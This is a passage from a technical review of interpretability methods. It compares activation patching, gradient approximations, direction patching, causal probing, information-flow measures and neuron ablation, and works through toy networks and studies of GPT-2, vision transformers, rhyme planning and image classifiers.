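A component's measured influence also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. One method of locating stored facts adds random noise to the words naming the subject, then restores parts of the model and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant and repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at a time at the last token. The highest score rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, at layers 30–34. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Influence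 looked more evenly spread across the layers with noise than with the constant.

### Direct and total effects

The measurements so far let every later component react to the change, so they give the total effect. To separate out the direct effect, researchers hold the later components at their original activity. Let $f(a, m)$ be the output when the component has activity $a$ and the later components have activities $m$, and let $m(a)$ be the activities that the later components take when they are free to react. If a researcher changes $a$ to $a'$, then

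$$\text{total effect} = f(a', m(a')) - f(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = f(a', m(a)) - f(a, m(a))$$

Suppose a head adds 3 to the difference between two logits, which causes a later head to subtract 1. Setting the first head's contribution to zero has a direct effect of −3, but the later head then no longer subtracts 1, so the total effect is −2. A head that affects the output only by supplying information to later components has a direct effect of zero, however large its total effect.

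Path patching changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves every other connection as it was. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B adjusts the strength of A's contribution.

### Gradient approximations

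Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component by estimating the result from the slope of the output with respect to the component's activity:

$$D(a') - D(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass gives the slope for every component, so a researcher needs only that pass and the two recorded runs to score them all.

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line between the two activities, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the small network from the start of this section computes its output by multiplying Y and G. When Y is 1, the slope with respect to G is 1, so the estimate correctly predicts that setting G to 0 lowers the output by 1. Suppose instead that the network adds Y and G and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5. With both units on, the sum is 2, and a small change in G doesn't affect the output. The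 slope and the estimated effect are therefore zero, although setting G to 0 still halves the network's accuracy.

Li and Janson object that a gradient is local and can misrepresent a component's importance in a highly non-linear model. Their own circuit search also uses gradients, but takes them at random points between a connection's normal value and its ablated value. On both tasks they tried, it found better circuits than edge attribution patching, which ranks connections by the simple gradient estimate.

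### Patching a single direction

Patching a direction leaves the rest of the activity alone. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity in the current run, $\mathbf{h}'$ is the activity in the other run, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, the new activity is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output in just the expected way through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three units:

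$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

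The first unit is informative but not influential, and the second is uninformative but could be influential. A direction that combines the two units passes a test for both properties, even though neither unit contributes to the network's normal computation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model has to track whether the repeated name comes first or second. They trained a direction to switch this information using distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that best produces a chosen change in output when patched. Patching the direction they found among the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward part reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names by 46.7%. But these 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so many patterns of activity across them cancel out. When Makelov and colleagues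 kept only the part of the direction that could reach the stream, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching all the neurons at once increased the difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part that the relevant later heads could not read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also have a part that cancels out, because a network's natural activity need not avoid such patterns. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network. After they remove the part that cancels out, patching moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of from 1 to 5, so 20% of the original effect remains.

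That figure comes from using the shortened direction without rescaling it to length 1, which the patching formula requires. With the rescaled direction, the patch changes the activity to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The network has only one output, so removing the cancelling part from any direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones.

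Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that patching the feed-forward direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can mislead here because it can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so changing the logit difference by nearly half is a large effect for one component. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction that forces the desired answer would succeed.

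The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the residual-stream direction switched 70% of answers and the feed-forward direction switched 4%. The case for calling the feed-forward direction illusory rests mainly on two results other than the disputed test. Patching the whole layer had no useful effect, and Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The layer's activity differed between the two kinds of sentence, but mostly along patterns that cancel out before they reach the residual stream.

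Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat this as one case of a wider problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that patching average differences, rebuilding activity from SAE features and distributed alignment search all produced activity outside the model's normal range. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But in one small constructed network, adding the average difference between two classes changes the answer for one of the inputs only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The researcher's explanation would then be wrong even though the output matched the prediction. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched activity close to natural activity. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty did this without making the patches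 less successful, although they note that it cannot rule out hidden pathways.

### Interventions built from probes

Researchers can also use a probe to decide what to change. They alter the activity until the property it detects is gone or different, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is informative only if the intervention changes the whole of that property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, test both conditions with separate "validation" probes:

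$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{goal}}), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q_{\text{after}}, Q_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

Here $P$ is the validation probe's prediction for the target property, and $Q$ is its prediction for a property that should stay the same. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible distance. When an intervention is meant to remove a property, the target is an even spread over that property's values, and the completeness formula includes a rescaling factor. Selectivity here describes an intervention and is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron or a probe. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero reliability if its completeness is zero.

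Every method that Canby and colleagues tested traded completeness against selectivity. A 2024 version of their paper gives both scores for BERT's final layer on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". Deleting the directions used by a series of linear probes scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Using the same probes to switch singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00 and 0.72. One non-linear method scored 0.89 and 0.40. In that version, Canby and colleagues found linear switching more reliable in the last three layers and non-linear methods more reliable in earlier layers. In the published version, they conclude that non-linear methods are almost always more reliable.

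Low scores limit what a researcher can infer. An incomplete intervention may leave behaviour unchanged because the model is using what remains of the property, and an unselective one may change behaviour by altering some other property. The more complete and reliable methods had larger effects on the model's behaviour, as expected if the model uses the property.

The scores are limited because they come from probes, which measure whether a property can still be decoded, not whether later layers can use what remains. The 2024 version also suggests that deletion scored so badly because it produces activity unlike any in the validation probes' training data, since no real English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that achieves perfect completeness on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller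 Pythia-70M, and is more reliable than three earlier methods on nearly all of the paper's tests. When completeness is perfect, any shortfall in reliability comes from selectivity.

### What each result supports

According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence from these interventions does not establish counterfactuals, the third rung of Pearl's ladder. An intervention shows what happens on average over a set of prompts, whereas a counterfactual is about one case, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt would have refused if a component's activity had been different.

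They argue that a successful patch shows only that changing a set of components is sufficient to shift the output. The components are necessary only if the output on a given input would have been different without them. Calling them *the* mechanism also requires ruling out other sets of components that could have the same effect. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they recommend running both the restoring and the corrupting test, but they regard this as a step towards establishing necessity, not proof of it.

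To measure a component's influence, researchers first have to choose a replacement value for it and decide whether later components may react. They can then compute the counterfactual directly because a network, unlike a patient in a medical trial, can process exactly the same prompt again with one component changed. For unit G, the replacement value alone determines whether the answer is "essential" or "irrelevant". Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a claim of necessity needs a model of what stays fixed.

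The same reasoning applies to steering. A direction that makes a model refuse more often doesn't necessarily isolate an internal variable for refusal, because it may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Evidence that it does isolate such a variable would include the direction working on new kinds of prompt and leaving unrelated behaviour alone.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical cases were patching results described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

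## How information and influence come apart inside a network

A component can carry complete information about a variable without influencing the output, or carry none and still have a large influence. Both cases occur in networks small enough to check by hand, even with a sound probe and a well-chosen replacement value. Researchers have recently reported similar mismatches in trained models.

### Three small networks

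In each of these networks, Y is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, that the network should report.

Suppose two units both copy Y, and the output uses one copy and gives the other a weight of zero. Like the first unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the ignored copy is informative but has no influence. It carries 1 bit about Y, the most possible. (It is not a backup component, because the output would still ignore it if the other copy failed.)

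Now let D be another fair coin toss, unrelated to Y, and let E be Y xor D, which is 1 if Y and D differ and 0 if they match. The output is D xor E:

| Y | D | E = Y xor D | Output = D xor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals Y. Each unit alone carries 0 bits about Y, but the two together carry 1 bit, as in Amjad and colleagues' example of two neurons. If a researcher sets D to 0, the output becomes E, which equals Y only in the half of cases where D was already 0. If the researcher sets E to 0, the output becomes D, which is independent of Y. Either change reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%.

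Replacing either unit with 1 or with a random value does the same damage, so the damage is not due to spoofing, which made unit G look essential under zero ablation. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) points out that cryptography uses this arrangement. E is an encrypted message and D is the key, and neither reveals anything alone.

A component can also control whether information about Y reaches the output without itself carrying any of that information. Let W be 0 or −2 with equal probability, whatever Y is, and let the output be Y + W if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0 the output equals Y, and when W is −2 the output is always 0, so the network is right 75% of the time. W carries 0 bits about Y, but setting it to 0 raises accuracy to 100%, and setting it to its average, −1, makes every output 0 and lowers accuracy to 50%. Panzeri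 and colleagues would call W permissive.

W carries 0.31 bits about the output, since the output is never 1 when W is −2. W would count as informative if the goal were to predict the output rather than Y. D and E would still count as uninformative, because they carry 0 bits about the output as well as about Y.

Influence can still be measured in bits. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes a measure that Ay and Polani proposed in 2008, which applies the mutual information formula to an experiment instead of to recordings. The researcher sets a component to random values, holds chosen other variables fixed, and computes how many bits the component's value provides about the output. The ignored copy scores 0 bits. D scores 1 bit with E held fixed, because the output then changes whenever D does. W scores 1 bit when Y is 1 and 0 bits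 when Y is 0, for an average of 0.5 bits. These scores agree with the ablations, but a researcher has to intervene to obtain them.

### Information flow from recordings alone

Neuroscientists can record from many sites but intervene at only a few, and some interventions are irreversible. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether recordings can show where to intervene, in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*. They used M-information flow, a measure from the 2020 paper that tracks how information about a chosen variable M, the "message", moves through the network.

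The 2020 paper requires that if no connection carries information about the message at one step, that information should not reappear later. Ordinary mutual information violates this requirement in the xor network, where neither D nor E on its own carries information about Y but the output does. Conditional mutual information fixes this by measuring what a unit adds once other units are known. Once E is known, D determines Y, so D carries 1 bit about Y conditional on E.

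It is less obvious which other units to condition on. One is too few if the network scrambles Y with two coin tosses instead of one. All of them is too many if D and E each have a duplicate, because a unit adds nothing once its duplicate is known. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore try every set of other units in the layer and take the largest result:

$$\mathcal{F}_M(V) = \max_{S}\; I\big(M;\,X(V)\mid X(S)\big)$$

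Here $X(V)$ is the activity of unit $V$, and $S$ is any set of other units in the same layer, including the empty set. The constructions score as follows:

| Unit | Information about Y | M-information flow | Accuracy with the unit set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% (unchanged) |
| D | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% (was 100%) |
| E | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% (was 100%) |
| W | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% (was 75%) |

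The new measure detects D and E. It still gives the ignored copy the maximum score and misses W, which provides no information about Y, regardless of what else is known. It also produces a new kind of false positive, because an unused copy of D would score 1 bit too.

Venkatesh and colleagues score a connection by multiplying the unit's flow by the size of the connection's weight. The ignored copy's connection scores zero, but only because the zero weight comes immediately after the copy. If the copy fed another unit that had no outgoing weight, the connection between them could have a high score but no effect.

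The measure also requires a lot of computation. A layer of three units has four possible sets $S$ for each unit, a layer of six has 32, and a layer of 4,096 has $2^{4095}$.

### Pruning by information flow

Since the counterexamples rule out a general guarantee, Venkatesh and colleagues tested how well the measure works in practice. They trained small classifiers on biased data and measured both "accuracy flow", which is information about the correct label, and "bias flow", which is information about a protected attribute such as sex. They then pruned connections by reducing their weights or setting them to zero, and measured how accuracy and bias changed. Bias here means how well one can guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output.

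They used three datasets:

- In the synthetic data, two of the three input features were informative about the label for only one group, and the third was equally informative for both.
- The Adult data came from the 1994 US census. The label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 and the protected attribute was sex. Venkatesh and colleagues sampled the records so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes.
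- The MNIST data were handwritten digits. The network had to separate 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even.

For each setup, they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. They removed one connection at a time and correlated its flow with the resulting change in accuracy or bias. A negative correlation means removing connections with more flow caused larger falls in accuracy or bias. The table lists the correlations by layer, starting with the layer nearest the input.

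| Data and hidden units | Accuracy flow and change in accuracy | Bias flow and change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 3 units | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Adult, 3 units | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Adult, 6 units | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST, 30 units | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

On the two smaller datasets, flow predicted the effect of pruning moderately well except in the last layer. The strongest correlation, −0.77, accounts for only about 59% of the variation between connections. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the last layer differs because the network has two output units, one for each answer, and cutting one connection affects only one of them.

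A connection's score includes its weight, which reflects influence rather than information, so weights alone may produce part of these correlations. Venkatesh and colleagues' pruning experiment is better evidence for the role of information. They gradually weakened the units or connections with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by 2. Their ranking of whole units did not use weights, yet pruning units worked about as well as pruning connections on the synthetic data and better on the Adult data. When they reversed the ranking on the synthetic data, bias rose and accuracy fell. On the Adult data, random pruning gave results between those of the original and reversed rankings.

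On MNIST, pruning by the ratio still reduced bias faster than accuracy, but it required pruning more units or connections, and the connection-by-connection relation almost vanished. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in a larger network. Their method of estimating information may also have contributed. To save time, they used a quick estimate based on correlations, which had given erratic results on the synthetic data but worked on the Adult data. They conclude that information flow can suggest targets for intervention. The evidence supports using it to shortlist components, for example for editing, more than to predict the effect of removing any one connection. Their largest network had only 30 hidden units, so the experiments provide little evidence about language models.

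### When information is written and when it is read

In a transformer, the mismatch between information and influence often depends on when the network writes a piece of information and when later layers read it. Suppose layer 4 writes the information at one position, and an attention head in layer 10 copies it to the final position, where it determines the answer. The information usually stays in the residual stream at the first position until the last layer, so a probe there succeeds from layer 4 onwards. But patching there changes the answer only until layer 10, because by then the head has already copied the information to the final position.

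The reverse mismatch can occur before layer 4, where the residual stream may already contain the inputs that layer 4 uses to compute the information. Patching those inputs changes the answer, even though a probe for the computed information fails there.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and gives each patch its own token position. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the model uses it to produce its answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles, until it made no mistakes on test images. They then copied activity between an image with a square and a rectangle and an image with only the square, and trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

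| Layers | Object tokens: probe | Object tokens: patching | CLS token: probe | CLS token: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Changes the count | Poor | No effect |
| Middle | Improving, but imprecise | Changes the count | Reaches about 90% | No effect |
| Final | Above 90% | No effect | Accurate | Changes the count |

The early-layer result is unsurprising, since patching in the rectangle's token adds an object to the image. In the middle layers, however, copying the square's activity from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square is in both images, so its token must also carry information about the rest of the image.

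Whatever information about the count an object's activity carries is imprecise, as the probes suggested. In one test, the original image had four objects and the altered image kept only one of them, a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activity from the run on the original image into the run on the altered one raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 6–8. Also copying the activity of one of the squares raised it to 3 at layers 6–7. No combination that Huang and Chang report restored the count to 4.

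Their preliminary explanation is that attention moves information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers. The CLS token already holds a good estimate of the count by then, but patching it has no lasting effect because attention keeps overwriting the patch with new signals. By the final layers the transfer is complete, so although the object tokens still hold the count, the model no longer uses it from there.

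The architecture guarantees part of this result, because only the CLS token reaches the classifier after the last layer. Object tokens at that depth cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain. The poor probe results in the middle layers are less reliable than the good results in later layers. Each probe had about 750 training images, 768 activity values and ten possible answers, so it may have missed information that was there. Several object tokens may also carry the count jointly. Huang and Chang studied one model and patched 20 pairs of images.

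### Which layers use the information

Information can be clearest before or after the layers where it has influence. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that activity reflects the size of numbers most clearly in late layers, while patching affects the model's number comparisons mainly in early ones. The early effect is small, a shift of 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of 78.6%. At layer 23, where the structure is clearest, patching moved the probability by 0.011, barely more than the 0.009 for a control. The paper notes that a single direction was patched, so late layers may use number size in a form that this test misses.

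Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report the opposite order. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. A probe predicted which of four levels the partner had from the model's activity just before it replied. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40.

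Okamoto and Sarti then added the difference in activity between two conversations at one layer and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer they recorded. A change at layer 8 had 1% of the full effect, while a change at layer 36 had 86%. They conclude that the model writes its estimate of expertise in early layers and uses it in late ones.

The experiment fits this description poorly. It changed the information at layer 8 and then let the model run to the end. If layer 36 used what layer 8 had written, the change should have had an effect, but it did not. More likely, later layers collect the information again from earlier in the conversation, or the added change was too small to matter once those layers had added their own output.

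Measuring the effect on a late probe is also a weakness, because a change made close to the probe has fewer layers in which to fade, and expertise was barely decodable at that depth. Okamoto and Sarti have some evidence about the model's output, since late patches replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens and patches at layer 8 replaced almost none. But they used only one model, on conversations it had written itself.

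### Planning a rhyme

Token position matters as much as layer. When a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "fright", its activity at the newline may already indicate that the second line will end in "night". Researchers want to know whether this activity is a plan, meaning that the second line depends on it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why decoding a future word from a model is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but counting requires no plan. They say a model plans only if some internal representation causes it to produce the later word and also to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", the model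 wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared decoding with patching in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word after it. They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". With the activity replaced at every layer, the second line switched to the other rhyme in the following share of cases:

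| Model | Activity replaced at the first line's last word | Activity replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All three models have information about the rhyme at the newline, but only Gemma-3-27B seems to depend on it. In the other two, later positions can attend directly to "fright" without using the information at the newline, which is then like the unused copy in the first small network.

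In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline partway through the layers. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, while patching the newline became effective and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Most of the transfer passes through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline switched 57% of the rhymes, while replacing the output of randomly chosen heads switched none.

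These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%. The model may also still use the newline when a patch there fails, because the first line's last word is unchanged and can still supply the original rhyme.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word steered the rhyme consistently, but adding it at the newline worked only in some models, including Gemma3 27B and the smaller Gemma2 9B. So size alone does not explain why some models use the newline.

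Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in that word. Its answer fit the original rhyme more often than chance, which shows that the earlier words in the second line led towards that rhyme. But the model could have chosen each of those words based on the last word of the first line, without representing the rhyme word to come. Steering the model at the last word of the first line doesn't settle the matter either, because that word sets the rhyme, and changing the model's activity there is much like changing the prompt.

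Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance. Before Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are already active, and setting such features to zero makes the model less likely to write "an". When the upcoming word takes "a", about as many of these features are active, but removing them has almost no effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter mainly when the model has to override its preference for "a", the more common article. The same kind of information can therefore affect the model's output on one input and not on another.

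### A perfect probe at every layer

In Chameleon-7B, a probe's accuracy does not show which layers are causally important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this model in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* because it was trained on both text and images. They gave it navigation problems, which describe a series of moves in words, and logic problems made of "True", "False", "and" and "or". A probe on the model's activity could tell the two kinds of problem apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers.

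They then removed one direction from the model's activity, the average difference between its representations of text tokens and image tokens. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic problems by 5.6. The navigation score fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, by no more than 6 at layers 0–4, and not at all at layer 20.

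The probe and the intervention concern different things, which makes the contrast between their results less striking. The probe identifies the type of problem, which it can do from words such as "left" and "forward", while the intervention changes the model's ability to solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the probe's perfect score to vocabulary. When they trained a probe on the direction they had removed, it was also perfect at layer 5, averaged 98% over layers 7–15, and fell to 68% over layers 16–31. At layer 5, that direction is both strongly informative and strongly influential.

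The model scored 42% on the navigation problems before the intervention and about 14% after it. These are yes-or-no questions about whether the moves lead back to the start, so guessing would give about 50%. Scores this low suggest that the model often gave no usable answer or kept choosing the wrong one, so the removed direction may affect how the model answers as well as how it reasons about space.

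To avoid the vocabulary problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained more probes on navigation problems alone, to predict whether the moves ended ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, the probe was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. In Emu3, it reached 90%, although the model itself answered only 12–18% of the same problems correctly. The researchers infer that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, in most of the models, including Emu3, the probe worked best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much processing. The probe may therefore have been adding up direction words itself instead of reading a result the model had computed.

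In Qwen3-VL-8B, a direction that carries relatively little information about the type of problem can still strongly affect performance on one task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed this direction as the average difference between the model's layer 8 activity on text and on images. A probe using only this direction identified the type of problem with 54% accuracy, while probes using random directions averaged 83%. Yet removing the direction from the model hurt performance on a task about the positions of coloured objects far more than removing any of 100 random directions did. Removing it had almost no effect on the navigation problems.

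## Selective neurons under ablation

Networks can be built by hand so that some informative neurons are useless and some uninformative ones are essential. To find out how often this happens in trained networks, researchers score neurons for informativeness and check whether ablating the high-scoring ones does the most damage. The relation they find ranges from negative to strongly positive. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured damage and which neurons they compared.

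### The first comparison

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained three image classifiers: a small network on the MNIST digits, an 11-layer network on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The two larger networks were convolutional, meaning that each unit applies the same small detector everywhere in the image. The researchers set one unit's activity to zero at a time and measured how much this raised the network's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on test images.

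They then compared this damage with each unit's class selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ablating the more selective of any two units always does more damage and −1 if it always does less. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

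Morcos and colleagues found that mutual information was generally a poor predictor too, so the choice of score does not explain these results. They saw a hint of a relation only in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying such units to understand a network could be misleading. This challenged a popular line of research that explained networks by showing which images activate each unit most. But Morcos and colleagues had tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A unit that detects vertical edges responds to images from every class, so its class selectivity is low, but later layers may rely on it heavily. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units selective for edge orientation reduced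 accuracy more than ablating units without this selectivity.

### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) argued that overall performance was the wrong measure of the damage from removing a unit. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene and found a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Another unit responded to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

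Such losses barely change overall accuracy, which averages over all classes. When one of 365 equally common classes loses 23 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. Some classes also gain slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

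Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that ablating more selective units reduces overall accuracy less. But they also found that it reduces accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Both results make sense for a unit that detects a single class, because removing it can only hurt accuracy on that class, while removing a unit that responds to many classes can affect all of them a little.

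When a unit is removed, accuracy changes across 365 classes, and the largest change may be large by chance. So Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. They then tested whether a unit's selectivity could predict which class would lose the most accuracy. A simple classifier, trained on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested on units from two others, predicted the right class for 38% of units. It did far better than random guessing but was still wrong for most units.

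Zhou and colleagues also found that removing ten units chosen for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. They call the chosen units the "most informative", but they picked them by finding which removals did the most damage. The experiment therefore shows that a few units can matter greatly for a class, but not that those units can be identified by how informative they are.

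### Simpson's paradox across layers

Amjad and colleagues still measured damage by overall accuracy, but they removed many neurons in sequence. They reasoned that most networks have more neurons than they need, so removing only one often changes nothing. They ranked neurons by a score such as mutual information, removed them from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from random removal. If informative neurons are influential, removing the least informative first should reduce accuracy less than removing neurons at random.

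When all the neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the less selective neurons did more damage than removing the more selective ones. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights but large in those trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the more selective neurons did more damage. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled.

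An invented example with three neurons in each of two layers shows how this can happen:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.1 bits | 4 points |
| 2 | First | 0.2 bits | 5 points |
| 3 | First | 0.3 bits | 6 points |
| 4 | Second | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| 5 | Second | 0.7 bits | 2 points |
| 6 | Second | 0.8 bits | 3 points |

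Within each layer, removing a more informative neuron does more damage. The rank correlation between informativeness and damage is 1 within each layer, but −0.54 across all six neurons. Removing the three least informative neurons in the whole network would remove the entire first layer.

The trained networks had the same structure. First-layer neurons detected general features that each carried little information about the class but that the second layer needed. The second layer combined them into features specific to certain classes, so its neurons were individually more informative but also more redundant, and the network could lose many of them without losing much accuracy. With dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the class than any second-layer neuron. Ranking both layers together and removing the lowest-ranked neurons first therefore removed mostly first-layer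 neurons, and accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached 100, the size of that layer.

Amjad and colleagues found the positive relation within layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, in networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their total input is positive. One exception was the second layer of the clothing network, where removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than removing neurons at random.

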